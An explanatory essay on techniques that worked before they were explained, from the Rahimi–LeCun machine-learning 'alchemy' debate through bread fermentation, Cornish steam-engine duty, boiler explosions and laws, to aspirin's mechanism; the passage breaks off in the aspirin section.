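# Technologies that worked long before anyone could explain them

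## What does it mean for a technology to work before it is explained?

People have often used a technique successfully for decades or centuries before anyone could explain why it worked. Bakers leavened bread for thousands of years without a settled idea of what yeast was. Steam engines pumped out mines before physicists had a science of heat, and surgeons put patients under ether without being able to explain what it does in the brain. Historians and economists study such cases to understand how invention and science depend on each other. People now also cite them as evidence in a dispute about machine learning, which produces programs that perform very well but that nobody can fully explain.

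The best-known exchange in that dispute took place in December 2017 at NIPS, a large annual machine learning conference. Ali Rahimi, a Google researcher, was there to accept an award he shared with Ben Recht for an older paper that had stood the test of time. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* reported that month that Rahimi told the audience, "Machine learning has become alchemy."

Rahimi acknowledged that alchemists had contributed to metallurgy, glass-making and medicine, and he compared these achievements to the successes of machine learning, such as programs that beat human players at Go, identify objects in pictures and recognize voices. But alchemists had also believed that they could turn base metals into gold, and scientists later had to dismantle two thousand years of alchemical theory. Rahimi was worried about how the new programs were being used. "We are building systems that govern healthcare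 and mediate our civic dialogue," he said, and he wanted such systems to rest on verified knowledge.

Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook and a pioneer of neural networks (programs that learn from examples), answered the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. "The engineering artifacts have almost always preceded the theoretical understanding," he wrote, and he listed examples: the lens and the telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the airplane before the aerodynamics of flight, radio and data communication before information theory, and the computer before computer science. He argued that theorists left to themselves study simple phenomena, and take up a complicated one only when it has acquired practical importance.

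LeCun thought the demand for theory had already done harm once. Training a neural network means searching for settings that make its errors small, and no theorem guaranteed that the search would find good ones. By his account, researchers therefore abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked, and turned to methods that came with such guarantees, "even 1957-style random feature methods". That phrase looks like a dig at Rahimi's own award-winning paper on random features. LeCun compared this to looking for lost car keys under the street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. He added that criticizing the field for its missing theory was like criticizing James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Carnot or Helmholtz, who helped found the physics behind it.

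Rahimi replied within hours in a milder tone, saying that the rigor he wanted was "simple experiments, simple theorems". LeCun agreed that these were good to have but doubted that simple theorems specific to neural networks existed, much as physicists have no general formula for three bodies moving under each other's gravity. Bystanders were divided, or at least thought the two men had talked past each other. The blog post *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017) objects that LeCun was rebutting points Rahimi had never made. Another post, *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, grants LeCun's point about practical work but argues that someone who wants to map the terrain, rather than find the keys, does well to start where it is easy to see. Hutson reports in *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?* that the following April, Rahimi and his collaborators presented a paper that documented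 examples of the problem and proposed remedies.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers still train neural networks by methods they found largely through trial and error, and they cite the steam engine and the airplane as earlier technologies that came before the theory explaining them. Yet Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, describes the same situation as "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic and knows neural networks about as well as LeCun does, but LeCun regards the lack of understanding as normal for new inventions, while Amodei thinks it has hardly ever happened before. Part of their disagreement is surely about history, but part of it comes from the word "understanding", which covers several different things.

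### Four kinds of understanding

Somebody who is said to understand a technique may have any of the following:

1. Knowledge that it works, meaning that it gives the wanted result often enough to rely on.
2. Knowledge of how to make it work. This is know-how, the ability to do the thing reliably, whether or not one can say why it succeeds.
3. Knowledge of why it works.
4. Knowledge of when it will fail.

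Bread shows how far a person can get with the first two. *History and Domestication of Saccharomyces cerevisiae in Bread Baking* (Lahue, Madden and colleagues, 2020) traces one simple method for baking leavened loaves to evidence from an Egyptian tomb of about 2400 BCE. For centuries European breweries sold yeast directly to bakers and housewives as foam or dregs from finished beer. In the 1780s and 1790s producers in England, Germany and the Netherlands began to sell it in pressed blocks of fermented hops, rye and malt, some only 4 to 6 percent yeast. By 1822 a buyer in Vienna could get dried yeast, though scientists had not yet agreed on what yeast was.

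An old household text called *Bread* shows what a cook could know without understanding why dough rises. It says that dough rises at seventy to ninety degrees (evidently Fahrenheit) and turns sour if it ferments too long or gets too hot. This advice is sound, and bakers could have learned what sours dough from spoiled loaves. The text's explanations are much worse. It calls rising "the first step towards destruction or putrefaction", and it claims that yeast does the same job as cream of tartar and soda because it contains the same ingredients. A cook could believe all of this and bake excellent bread, but would have had no particular reason to expect that scalding water ruins yeast, which it does because yeast is alive.

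Lahue and colleagues caution that bakers were well aware that they relied on living beings, and very often named them, even if they did not describe them as a biologist would. In this the bakers were ahead of some of the best chemists in Europe. Barnett's *Beginnings of microbiology and biochemistry* recounts how Justus von Liebig and Friedrich Wöhler responded in 1839 to reports that yeast was an organism. They printed an anonymous skit in their own journal about a tiny animal, shaped like a distilling apparatus, that swallowed sugar and excreted alcohol.

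Winemakers felt the lack of the other two kinds of knowledge more sharply. France was the world's greatest wine producer in the early nineteenth century, but vast quantities of its wine turned to vinegar or developed bad flavors for reasons nobody knew. In 1803 the Institut de France offered a medal worth a kilogram of gold to anyone who could say what distinguishes substances that act as ferments from those that undergo fermentation. It received no satisfactory answer. The growers knew how to make wine, but they could not say why a given lot had spoiled, so they had little basis for preventing the next loss.

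The economic historian Joel Mokyr has built a theory of economic growth on a similar distinction. According to an Econlib article on his work, he separates prescriptive knowledge, the recipes that a master passes to an apprentice, from propositional knowledge of why a recipe works. Recipes alone can lead to dead ends. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025) awarded Mokyr half of that year's economics prize and credited him with showing that innovations follow one another in a self-generating process only when people also have scientific explanations for why things work. Before the industrial revolution, people often lacked such explanations, which made it hard to build on discoveries.

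Mokyr's two categories have no separate place for knowledge of when a technique fails, which is the kind that matters most in this section. From here on, an explanation means an account of why a technique works that includes the conditions under which it would stop working. Those conditions make the account possible to check. In 1810 the French food manufacturer François Appert described how to preserve food by sealing it in vessels and heating them in boiling water, and the method worked even without a correct explanation. The chemist Joseph Gay-Lussac found that the air left in such vessels lacked oxygen, and concluded that fermentation and decay require oxygen. If so, any air containing oxygen should start the process. In 1837 Theodor Schwann boiled yeast and sugar solution in four stoppered flasks, then let unheated air into two and air that had passed through a red-hot glass tube into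 the other two. The heated air still contained 19.4 percent oxygen, yet only the flasks with unheated air fermented. Schwann concluded that the cause was something in the air that heat destroys.

### Explained at what level?

Several dates are defensible for when scientists explained fermentation. In 1789 Antoine Lavoisier showed that it turns sugar into alcohol and carbonic acid gas. His proportions were well off, but by 1815 Gay-Lussac had figures within a quarter of a percentage point of the modern ones. Chemists could now say what went in and what came out, but they had no good idea what caused the change. In 1836 and 1837 Schwann, Charles Cagniard-Latour and Friedrich Kützing, working independently with improved microscopes, identified yeast as a living thing. Lahue and colleagues note that scientists tend to date the discovery to 1859, when J. H. van den Broek described the cells. In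 1860 Louis Pasteur tied fermentation firmly to the life of the yeast cell, but on the question of how the sugar was chemically decomposed he wrote, "I confess that I simply do not know." In 1897 Buchner got fermentation from yeast extract with no cells in it, which opened the way to studying the enzymes responsible. Chemists balanced the overall equation only in the early twentieth century.

Each of these findings explains why dough rises but leaves a deeper question open. So the statement that a technique worked "before it was explained" is incomplete unless it specifies the level of explanation. The deepest level is not necessarily the useful one. Barnett describes how Monsieur Bigo, an alcohol producer near Lille, consulted Pasteur because his fermentations were failing badly. Under the microscope, Pasteur saw globules that were round when a batch was going well and lengthened as it deteriorated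 and began to produce lactic acid. He could tell a good vat from a bad one without being able to name the chemical steps in either process.

The telescope, the first item on LeCun's list, was also understood at one level before it was invented and at another only afterward. *The invention of the telescope* describes earlier experimenters who knew that a device for sharp, enlarged images needed at least two optical parts. Spectacle makers then found a combination that worked. Kepler supplied the first theory of the instrument in *Dioptrice*, in response to the discoveries that Galileo had announced with it in 1610. Museo Galileo's *Conceiving New Telescopes* points out that in 1611, while the instrument Galileo had perfected by successive attempts was changing astronomy, Kepler worked out from the laws of optics a different design that nobody had yet built. Galileo's attempts had improved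 the kind of telescope he already had, whereas Kepler had a theory in the strict sense, a set of general principles from which one can calculate the behavior of many cases, including untried ones.

### Tested range and extrapolation

A person without a theory can still have a great deal of experience, but that experience never covers every condition. The tested range of a technique is the set of conditions (size, load, temperature, dose, kind of input) under which people have tried it. For the cook's dough, it includes temperatures of seventy to ninety degrees. "Keep the dough at that temperature and it will rise" is an empirical rule, a regularity that someone has found in past cases and uses without a theory to explain it. Extrapolation means using a rule or a theory outside its tested range.

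Temperature is an easy case, because a cook can see that ninety-five is more than ninety. Other conditions are harder to notice. Lahue and colleagues explain that very sweet or salty dough puts yeast under osmotic stress, which roughly means that it draws water out of the cells, and that freezing and drying damage yeast in other ways. A baker who had only ever made plain fresh dough might apply the usual rule to a rich sweet one, at the usual temperature, and never suspect that they were extrapolating. In Bigo's vats, the condition that mattered was which microbes were growing, and a distiller could not check that without a microscope. A tested range therefore depends on more conditions than its users can list, and one thing an explanation adds is a way to tell which ones matter.

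Theories also have limits. Simon and colleagues observe that every branch of physical science breaks down outside certain conditions, and that teachers explain these limits along with the science so that people can use it reliably. A rule without a theory behind it usually comes with no stated limits, so its users tend to discover them when the rule fails.

### Neural networks

A neural network is a program built from layers of simple units, each of which combines numbers from the previous layer and passes on a result. The strength of each connection is an adjustable number called a parameter, and a large network has billions of them. To train the network, developers run it on many examples, measure how far its outputs are from the ones they want, and use a formula to adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error. They do this repeatedly, and nobody writes down the rules that the finished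 network follows.

The question about levels applies here too. Simon and colleagues list what the developers specify: the architecture (how the units connect), the data, the task (the measure of error) and the learning rule that adjusts the parameters. Researchers can see all of this and record every parameter at every step of training. Simon and colleagues think complexity is the obstacle to explanation. Amodei compares the process to growing a plant. The gardener chooses the species, water, sunlight and trellis, which roughly determine where the plant will grow, but nobody can predict its exact shape. He adds that people understand many systems, such as snowflakes and economies, in principle but not in detail. That remark fits a little awkwardly with his word "unprecedented", although none of his examples is a machine built to do a job.

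Yiran Chen of Duke University, quoted in Synced, thought that Rahimi and LeCun did not really contradict each other, and the four kinds of understanding suggest why. LeCun was defending people who know that their methods work and how to make them work. Rahimi was asking why they work, and he had in mind hospitals and elections, where it is important to know when a system will fail. He could make that complaint and still accept that telescopes and engines came before their theories. The two men differed over what this history shows about relying on something nobody can explain, which is the question for all the cases ahead. The steam engine is the natural case to begin with, since LeCun and Simon and colleagues both cite it. Quanta Magazine's 2021 column *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge*, which takes LeCun's side, calls the thermodynamics that grew out of the steam engine perhaps the best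 illustration of practice leading to theory.

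## How did steam engines improve for a century without thermodynamics?

Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Dartmouth in Devon, had an engine pumping water out of a coal mine by 1712. Physicists did not settle what limits the work such an engine can get from its heat until around 1850. Yet by 1838 the average Cornish engine did nearly nine times as much work on a bushel of coal as the average engine John Smeaton had surveyed at Newcastle in 1769. The builders achieved this without thermodynamics, the theory of how heat and work are related, but they did have some science.

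### Newcomen's engine

A Newcomen engine had a heavy beam that rocked on a pivot. From one end hung a rod that worked the pumps in the mine. From the other hung a piston, which fitted into an upright cylinder with an open top. The cycle went as follows:

1. Steam from the boiler, at about the pressure of the outside air, flows into the cylinder under the piston. The weight of the pump rod at the far end of the beam pulls the piston up.
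2. The steam valve closes and a jet of cold water sprays into the cylinder. The steam condenses into a little water and leaves a partial vacuum.
3. The air outside presses the piston down into the nearly empty space. The beam tips, and its other end hauls up the pump rod and the water from the mine.
4. The used water drains away, stray air escapes through what builders called the snifting valve, and the steam valve opens again. The engine could repeat this up to about fifteen times a minute.

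In Newcomen's engine, air pressure did the lifting, and the steam only created the vacuum. The relevant science was about seventy years old. In the 1640s Evangelista Torricelli argued that air has weight and that a vacuum is possible. In the 1650s Otto von Guericke pumped the air out from under pistons and used the pressure above them to lift heavy loads. Denis Papin, a former assistant of the physicist Christiaan Huygens, later proposed making the vacuum by boiling water at the bottom of a cylinder and letting the steam condense. Newcomen added a separate boiler and automatic valves.

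Anyone who knew this science could calculate how hard the piston would push. The atmosphere presses with nearly 15 pounds on each square inch, or about 6,600 pounds on a piston two feet across if the vacuum is perfect. But nobody could use this science to calculate how much coal the engine ought to burn. Builders thought of the fire as a means of making steam. They did not think of heat as the source of the work and had no idea how much work a given amount of heat could do.

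In *The Rise of Modern Science as a Fundamental Pre-Condition*, the historian H. Floris Cohen (2009) argues that Newcomen could not have built his steam engine without an idea from seventeenth-century European science. This is nearly the opposite of the popular saying that science owes more to the steam engine than the steam engine owes to science. Cohen points out that other civilizations had mechanics as gifted as Newcomen, such as the Chinese official Su Sung, who built a huge and intricate water clock in the eleventh century. In Cohen's view, they lacked the idea of making a vacuum on purpose so that the atmosphere would do work, which went against common sense everywhere.

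The historian Anton Howes used to tell a similar story and now doubts it. In 1615, almost three decades before Torricelli's work, the French engineer Salomon de Caus described a fountain that ran on sunlight. Copper vessels heated by day and forced water out through a pipe, then cooled at night and drew more water up from a cistern. Thomas Savery's steam pump of the 1690s worked on much the same principle, and people were still using and improving such pumps decades later. Howes thinks somebody could have got from there to an engine like Newcomen's without any of the science in between.

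De Caus thought his fountain worked because nature abhors a vacuum. That explanation was good enough for building one, but it gave him no reason to expect that suction would stop lifting water at about 34 feet, the most that air pressure can push it up. That limit constrained Savery's pumps in deep mines. Howes's route to the engine is possible, though no inventor seems to have followed it as far as a piston, and Cohen's "could not" is hard to prove. Whichever of them is correct, the popular saying is about right for heat but quite wrong for air pressure.

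### Smeaton, Watt and the coal bill

Newcomen's engine then hardly improved for fifty years, although every large one burned £3,000 worth of coal a year and its owners had every reason to want a better one. Trial and error evidently doesn't guarantee much progress by itself. William Pole's *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844) describes how Cornish engineers made the fireplace smaller and then larger again, led the flame around the boiler in a spiral, and even tried boilers made of granite. Pole says all these attempts failed. They were all changes to the boiler, since nobody seems to have thought of improving the engine itself.

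Smeaton, a civil engineer, began by measuring the performance of the fifteen Newcastle engines. His results survive in the unit that later became standard, called duty, which is the number of pounds of water an engine raised by one foot per bushel of coal. The average was 5.59 million, the worst engine managed 3.22 million and the best 7.44 million. Engines of the same type differed by more than a factor of two, so there was a lot to learn from comparing them. Smeaton's own improved engines gave 40 or 50 percent more duty than the old ones.

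James Watt, a Glasgow instrument maker, made a larger gain by thinking about where the heat went. In Newcomen's engine, the jet of cold water that condensed the steam also chilled the cylinder, so the next charge of steam had to reheat it. Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel that stayed cold. *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* quotes his 1769 statement that the cylinder must "be kept as hot as the steam that enters it", in which he recommended a casing of wood or a jacket of steam. Watt reasoned well about heat, but he had no theory from which to calculate how efficient an engine might become.

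Smeaton doubted the reports of how well Watt's engines performed, so in about 1778 he tested two of them, at Birmingham and Hull. He measured duties of about 18 and 18.5 million and concluded that Watt's engines did double the duty of his own. According to Pole, Smeaton then asked permission to fit Watt's condenser to his old engines. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton charged their Cornish customers according to how far their engines outperformed two older ones that a committee had tested at the Poldice mine in 1778.

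Some twenty years later Watt visited a Cornish mine to see an engine that did 27 million. He pronounced it perfect and reportedly said that nobody could expect any further improvement. The best engine of 1835 did more than three times as well:

| Year | Engines | Average duty (millions) | Best engine (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1769 | 15 Newcomen engines, Newcastle | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| 1778 | 2 Watt engines, tested by Smeaton | about 18 | 18.5 |
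| 1793 | 17 Watt engines, Cornwall | 19.6 | |
| 1812 | 21 engines, Cornwall | 19.3 | |
| 1820 | 46 engines, Cornwall | 28.7 | 41.3 |
| 1828 | 57 engines, Cornwall | 37.1 | 76.8 |
| 1835 | 51 engines, Cornwall | 47.8 | 91.7 |
| 1838 | 61 engines, Cornwall | 48.7 | 84.2 |

Dividing an engine's duty by the energy in a bushel of coal gives its efficiency in the modern sense. A Cornish bushel weighed about 94 pounds, and a pound of good coal releases about 10.9 million foot-pounds of heat, so a bushel contains roughly 1,020 million foot-pounds. The Newcastle average is therefore 5.59/1,020, or about 0.55 percent, and the best Cornish engine of 1835 reached 91.7/1,020, or about 9 percent. These figures are rough because a bushel is a measure of volume and its weight varied, but a duty of ten million foot-pounds always corresponds to an efficiency close to 1 percent.

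### Lean's Engine Reporter

The table shows no progress between 1793 and 1812, but the average then rises two and a half times in 26 years. In 1811 a group of Cornish mine owners hired Joel Lean, a respected mine engineer, to inspect their engines and publish a monthly report. *Lean's Engine Reporter* listed each engine's duty, coal consumption, load, cylinder size, and number and length of strokes, and described its design. Nuvolari, in *Data for engineering design*, explains why competitors accepted this disclosure. Coal came to Cornwall by sea from Wales and was expensive. Investors usually held shares in several mines, so they cared about the whole district's engines. Engineers, whom the mines hired job by job, could use good duty figures to advertise themselves.

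Publication may have helped even when nobody built anything new. One Boulton and Watt engine, at the Stray Park mine, did 16 million when Lean first reported on it in 1811 and 32 million three years later. The larger gains came from new designs that used high-pressure steam expansively. These engines admitted steam for only the first part of the stroke, then shut the valve and let the trapped steam push the piston the rest of the way as it expanded. Watt had tried expansive working in the 1780s with steam at his usual low pressure. He calculated that it would give 26 million, but Lean could find no record of an engine that had done so, according to a quotation in Grace's Guide, a site on British industrial history. Cornish engineers combined expansion with the much higher-pressure steam from Richard Trevithick's boilers.

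Cornish engineers had no theory to explain the result. According to Nuvolari, they made small changes to whichever designs had done best. He cites this as an example of the historian Walter Vincenti's point that engineers collect data systematically to get around a missing science. They also largely stopped taking out patents. Cornwall's share of British steam patents fell from 9.4 percent before 1813 to 0.9 percent between 1813 and 1852, the period in which it built the best engines. The *Reporter*'s contribution to the improvement is hard to determine, because high-pressure steam arrived at about the same time and expensive coal gave Cornwall a stronger motive to improve its engines than other places had. But manufacturers in the north of England could have used high-pressure steam too, and most of them stayed with Watt's low-pressure engine until at least the late 1840s.

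Arthur Woolf, one of Cornwall's leading engineers, did have a theory, but it was wrong and it misled him. He designed an engine in which steam expanded first in a small cylinder and then in a large one. He believed that steam at 20 pounds per square inch would expand to twenty times its volume before its pressure fell to that of the atmosphere, that steam at 30 pounds would expand thirty times, and so on. The true figure for 20 pounds is a little over two. *The Pursuit of Efficiency* recounts that he therefore made the first cylinder far too small, and that when the engine failed he looked for a leak in the pistons instead of questioning his rule. After years of trial and error he got the design to beat Watt's engine, but by then other Cornish engineers had overtaken it with gradual improvements to ordinary engines.

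### Palmer's objection

Engineers elsewhere in Britain often did not believe the Cornish figures. In 1838 G. H. Palmer disputed them in a paper to the Institution of Civil Engineers, *On the Application of Steam as a Moving Power*. He reasoned from the caloric theory, in which heat is a weightless fluid that flows from hot bodies to cold ones, and calculated that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million. The Cornish engineers were reporting about twice that for their best engines. Palmer did not question their sincerity, Nuvolari reports, but he would not accept duties "surpassing the limits Nature has assigned steam to perform". In 1839 Robert Armstrong, who wrote a book on boilers, called the figures "gross exaggerations".

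Palmer was right to ask for strong evidence, since it is usually sensible to distrust a machine that seems to break a law of nature. But by 1838 he had that evidence. The average for all the engines in the *Reporter* had been above his limit every year since 1832. Either his limit was wrong, or Lean's family had been publishing false figures for dozens of engines every month to mine owners who could compare them with their own coal bills.

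Trevithick had faced the same choice ten years earlier. In a letter of December 1828, printed in Grace's Guide's *Tubular Boiler, Superheating Steam, and Surface Condenser*, he wrote that there was something in the performance of two engines at the Binner Downs mine "which as yet has not been accounted for". The facts differed very widely from all former opinions, he said, but the mine's chief engineer had stated them so plainly that he could not doubt them. Trevithick knew less theory than Palmer, but he reached the better conclusion by accepting the reported facts.

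### Carnot's limit

Sadi Carnot, a French army officer, had also believed in caloric, so that belief alone does not explain Palmer's mistake. In 1824 Carnot published an essay now available in English as *Reflections on the motive power of heat*, with a commentary by the physicist Lord Kelvin. He wrote that the theory of steam engines was "very little understood" and that people were still trying to improve them almost by chance. He wanted to know whether there was any limit to what the engines could achieve, and whether another substance, such as air, might work better than steam.

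Carnot noticed that a steam engine needs something cold as well as something hot. Heat enters the steam at the boiler and leaves it at the condenser, and he compared this to falling water driving a mill. He then imagined an ideal engine that wastes none of the fall. Such an engine can also run backward, using work to carry heat from the cold body back to the hot one. If another engine could get more work from the same heat, one could use part of its output to drive the ideal engine backward and return all the heat to the boiler, with work left over. The pair would produce work forever from nothing. Carnot took that to be impossible, so no engine can outperform the ideal one. The limit therefore depends only on the two temperatures, not on whether the engine runs on steam, air or alcohol vapor.

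He did not know how it depends on them, and said so. He also thought that all the heat that entered an engine came out again at the bottom, whereas in fact some of it turns into work. Between the late 1840s and early 1850s Kelvin, Rudolf Clausius and James Joule corrected this, and in 1854 the Glasgow engineering professor Macquorn Rankine gave engineers a rule equivalent to the modern formula:

maximum efficiency = 1 − Tc/Th

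Here Th is the temperature at which the engine takes in heat and Tc the temperature at which it gives heat up, both measured from absolute zero. For example, steam at 40 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure is at about 141 °C, or 414 kelvins. With a condenser at 40 °C, or 313 kelvins, any engine could convert at most 1 − 313/414, or about 24 percent, of the heat it takes in into work. This corresponds to a duty of roughly 250 million, so Palmer's limit was too low by a factor of more than five.

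Carnot's argument also explains most of what engineers had learned by experience. He argued that to get the maximum work, nothing in the engine should change temperature except by changing volume, so hot things should never touch cold ones. Newcomen's engine violated this condition at every stroke, when cold water hit the hot cylinder. Watt's separate condenser removed much of the problem. Expansive working helps because the steam cools by pushing the piston, and high pressure helps because high-pressure steam is hotter.

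Engineers took a long time to make use of Carnot's work. Émile Clapeyron recast it in mathematical form in 1834, but according to *The Pursuit of Efficiency*, neither he nor his colleagues seem to have seen a use for it in designing engines. In the first half of the nineteenth century, some builders insulated their cylinders and others didn't, even though Watt had recommended it in 1769. Then in the 1850s the Glasgow shipbuilder John Elder, who knew Rankine and probably had his advice on steam jackets, revived the two-cylinder engine for ships. His *Valparaiso* burned 25 percent less coal than an equivalent single-cylinder ship. Alfred Holt went further in the 1860s with steamships economical enough for the China tea trade. By about 1890, engines with three stages of expansion burned one and a half pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, compared with five for a typical ocean steamship in earlier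 years.

Theory deserves only part of the credit. The best Cornish engine of 1835 had a duty of 91.7 million, or about two pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, which was less than half what the typical steamship used thirty years later. The comparison is rough, because a slow pumping engine on land has an easier job than a ship's engine, but it suggests that most of the improvement had come from know-how that no one could yet explain. Elder's main ideas were also old, since Watt had proposed the jacket and Woolf had built two-cylinder engines. Theory gave engineers a reason to pick those ideas out of the many that people had tried and dropped.

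Theory also helps explain why Cornish progress slowed. Nuvolari dates the rapid gains to the years between 1811 and about 1846, after which Cornish engineers ran into diminishing returns. Their engines were 9 percent efficient against a ceiling of about 24 percent, so they clearly had not reached the limit of what steam could do. Without Carnot, one might have guessed otherwise, as Watt apparently did in his own day. The engineers had probably got most of what small changes to one kind of engine could give.

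### Why boilers burst

Cornish engineers could improve duty by trial and error because the trials cost little money. If an engine wasted coal, its engineer could see this in the next month's figures and try something else. A weak boiler, however, might give no sign of trouble until it killed the people around it. Many people blamed high-pressure steam, and some in Britain talked of banning it. Partington, in *An historical and descriptive account of the steam engine*, reprints parliamentary evidence in which three of the largest Cornish mines said they hoped the legislature would not ban it.

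The worst safety record was on American rivers. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* counts 185 steamboats that blew up on western waters and 45 in the rest of the country in the three decades after the first explosion in 1816. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate of about 3,270 deaths nationwide between 1816 and 1848. Steamboat engineers sometimes served apprenticeships of only three months, and critics accused them of drunkenness and negligence.

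There were many theories about why boilers exploded. Some people thought that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen exploded. Others thought that water flashed into steam so violently when it reached overheated metal that the boiler burst, which would have made an engineer afraid to add water to a boiler that was running low. Western steamboat men believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could cause an explosion. Practitioners also knew from experience that explosions tended to happen when the water was low, but they could not say why.

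In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* near Memphis killed about sixty people, and the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to investigate. This was the first federal grant for scientific research. Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor, led the work. His team watched water boil in a small glass cylinder and tested a larger iron boiler. They found that water did not decompose into explosive gas. Injecting water into a boiler full of very hot steam lowered the pressure, and adding more water lowered it further. In a quarry outside the city, they slowly raised the pressure in test boilers until the boilers burst, which showed that an explosion did not require a sudden rise in pressure. Another group measured how iron and copper lose strength when hot.

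These results explain the rule about low water. Most explosions happened at or near docks. The pumps that fed the boilers ran off the main shaft, so they stopped when the boat stopped, but the crew kept the fires going to have steam ready for departure. The water level fell, and the fire heated and weakened the exposed metal. One remedy was a pump with its own engine, which rivermen called the doctor. It came into wide use in the years before 1852. The Institute's report reached few rivermen, because the original printing was only 500 copies. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts from it in a printing of 10,000 copies.

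### Laws and codes

Congress did not act on the report until after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838. Langlois and colleagues put the number of dead at 151, while Invention & Technology estimates more than 300 people aboard and 117 survivors. The resulting law required owners to have their boilers inspected twice a year, but it set no standard for the inspection, and the inspector's only income was the five-dollar fee that the owner paid. Many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent, and even an honest inspector could learn almost nothing by just looking at a boiler.

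A second law, in 1852, created a federal inspection service with the power to order changes and license engineers. It required an adequate supply of feed water and safety valves, one of them in a locked case so that nobody could tamper with it. It also capped working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch and required a yearly hydrostatic test, in which inspectors filled the boiler with cold water and pumped it up to one and a half times its working pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a boiler that failed the test would split or leak instead of exploding. Inspectors could therefore check safely, without a theory of explosions, that a boiler would hold more pressure than it would meet in service. The test didn't cover the danger of overheated metal, so the rule about feed water was still necessary.

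To find out which of these measures worked, Langlois and colleagues compiled the explosions on western rivers for each year from 1825 to 1860 and divided them by the distance that passengers and crew traveled. Averaging their yearly figures gives about 44 explosions per billion person-miles in 1825–29, 9 in 1847–51 and 2.3 in 1853–60. Safety was therefore improving well before any law was effective. Their statistical analysis showed no detectable effect from the 1838 law but a clear one from the 1852 law. Over the eight years after the 1852 law, the explosion rate was a little more than a third of what the earlier pattern would have predicted. When they repeated the analysis as if that law had come in 1848 or 1850, they found no such effect.

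The paper by Langlois and colleagues is a first draft, and its before-and-after comparison cannot fully separate the law's effect from that of other changes at the time. Doctor pumps, better water gauges, stronger wrought-iron boiler heads and the Institute's findings all spread in the years just before 1852. The researchers suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal regulation. They did not test this, and the two effects are difficult to separate because people who knew why boilers burst were better able to write a useful law.

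On land there was no such system. In 1855 a group in Manchester founded an association, explicitly modeled on *Lean's Engine Reporter*, to report on the safety and efficiency of its members' boilers, but only a small fraction of steam users joined. In the United States, boiler explosions increased as the number of boilers grew. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, counts 159 explosions in 1880, the year the society was founded, and more than 2,000 over the next decade.

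By then thermodynamics was thirty years old, but it is a theory of how much work heat can do and can't be used to calculate when a riveted seam will give way. If anything, it gave engineers a reason to use hotter steam at higher pressures. Typical pressures rose from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890, partly because users turned them up to get more work out of the same boiler. In 1905 a boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. ASME drafted a short set of rules, including a limit of 25 pounds for cast-iron boilers, which the Massachusetts legislature endorsed. In 1914 ASME published its first full Boiler Code, over the protests of some manufacturers and railroad managers.

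## How were aspirin and anesthesia used when nobody knew how they worked?

The German company Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and nobody found out how it relieves pain until 1971. Surgeons have used general anesthesia since 1846, and researchers still disagree about how it works. Doctors judged these drugs by their results, but the results were hard to interpret because a sick person may recover without treatment or die in spite of it. A drug can therefore do harm for years before anyone notices.

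### How aspirin works

People had treated fever and pain with willow bark since antiquity, and nineteenth-century chemists traced the effect to salicylic acid and related compounds. Salicylic acid is hard on the stomach, and the father of Felix Hoffmann, a young Bayer chemist, could no longer take it for his arthritis without vomiting. *The mechanism of action of aspirin* (Vane and Botting, 2003) reports that Hoffmann searched the literature for a way to attach an acetyl group (a small cluster of atoms) to the acid. He made the compound, aspirin, in 1897, and his father was among the first to try it. Charles Gerhardt had made a form of it in 1853, according to *From plant extract to molecular panacea*, but Bayer's chemists produced a stable version that the company could sell.

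Aspirin inhibits many enzymes in the laboratory, and researchers proposed one after another as the explanation for how it worked. In most cases, inhibiting the enzyme took more aspirin than a patient's blood ever contains. The drugs that blocked a given enzyme best were also not the ones that best reduced inflammation, and nobody could explain why blocking it would relieve pain, fever and swelling all at once.

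John Vane, a British pharmacologist, was studying allergic reactions in guinea pig lungs when he and Priscilla Piper found that the lungs released prostaglandins, hormone-like substances, and that aspirin reduced the release. While writing a review one weekend, Vane realized that tissues released far more prostaglandin than they had contained, so they had to be making it on the spot. He thought aspirin might stop them from making it. On Monday he took an extract of broken-up lung cells and added arachidonic acid, the raw material for prostaglandins, and varying doses of different drugs. Aspirin and two similar drugs cut production, and larger doses cut it more. A steroid, an antihistamine and morphine had little or no effect. Two colleagues then gave 600 milligrams of aspirin to three volunteers. An hour later, the volunteers' platelets, the cell fragments that help blood clot, produced far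 less prostaglandin.

Later work filled in the steps:

1. Injured or inflamed tissue frees arachidonic acid from its cell membranes.
2. The acid enters a narrow channel in an enzyme called cyclooxygenase, or COX, which converts it into a precursor of the prostaglandins.
3. Other enzymes turn the precursor into prostaglandins that cause swelling, pain and fever. In platelets, they turn it into thromboxane, which makes the platelets clump.
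4. Aspirin leaves its acetyl group on one spot in the wall of the channel, an amino acid known as serine 530, and arachidonic acid can no longer get in.
5. The attachment is permanent. Most cells can make fresh enzyme, but platelets have no nucleus and cannot, so theirs stays blocked for the rest of their ten-day lives.

Aspirin's effect on prostaglandins also explains some of its side effects. Prostaglandins protect the stomach lining, so a drug that stops the body from making them tends to irritate the stomach.

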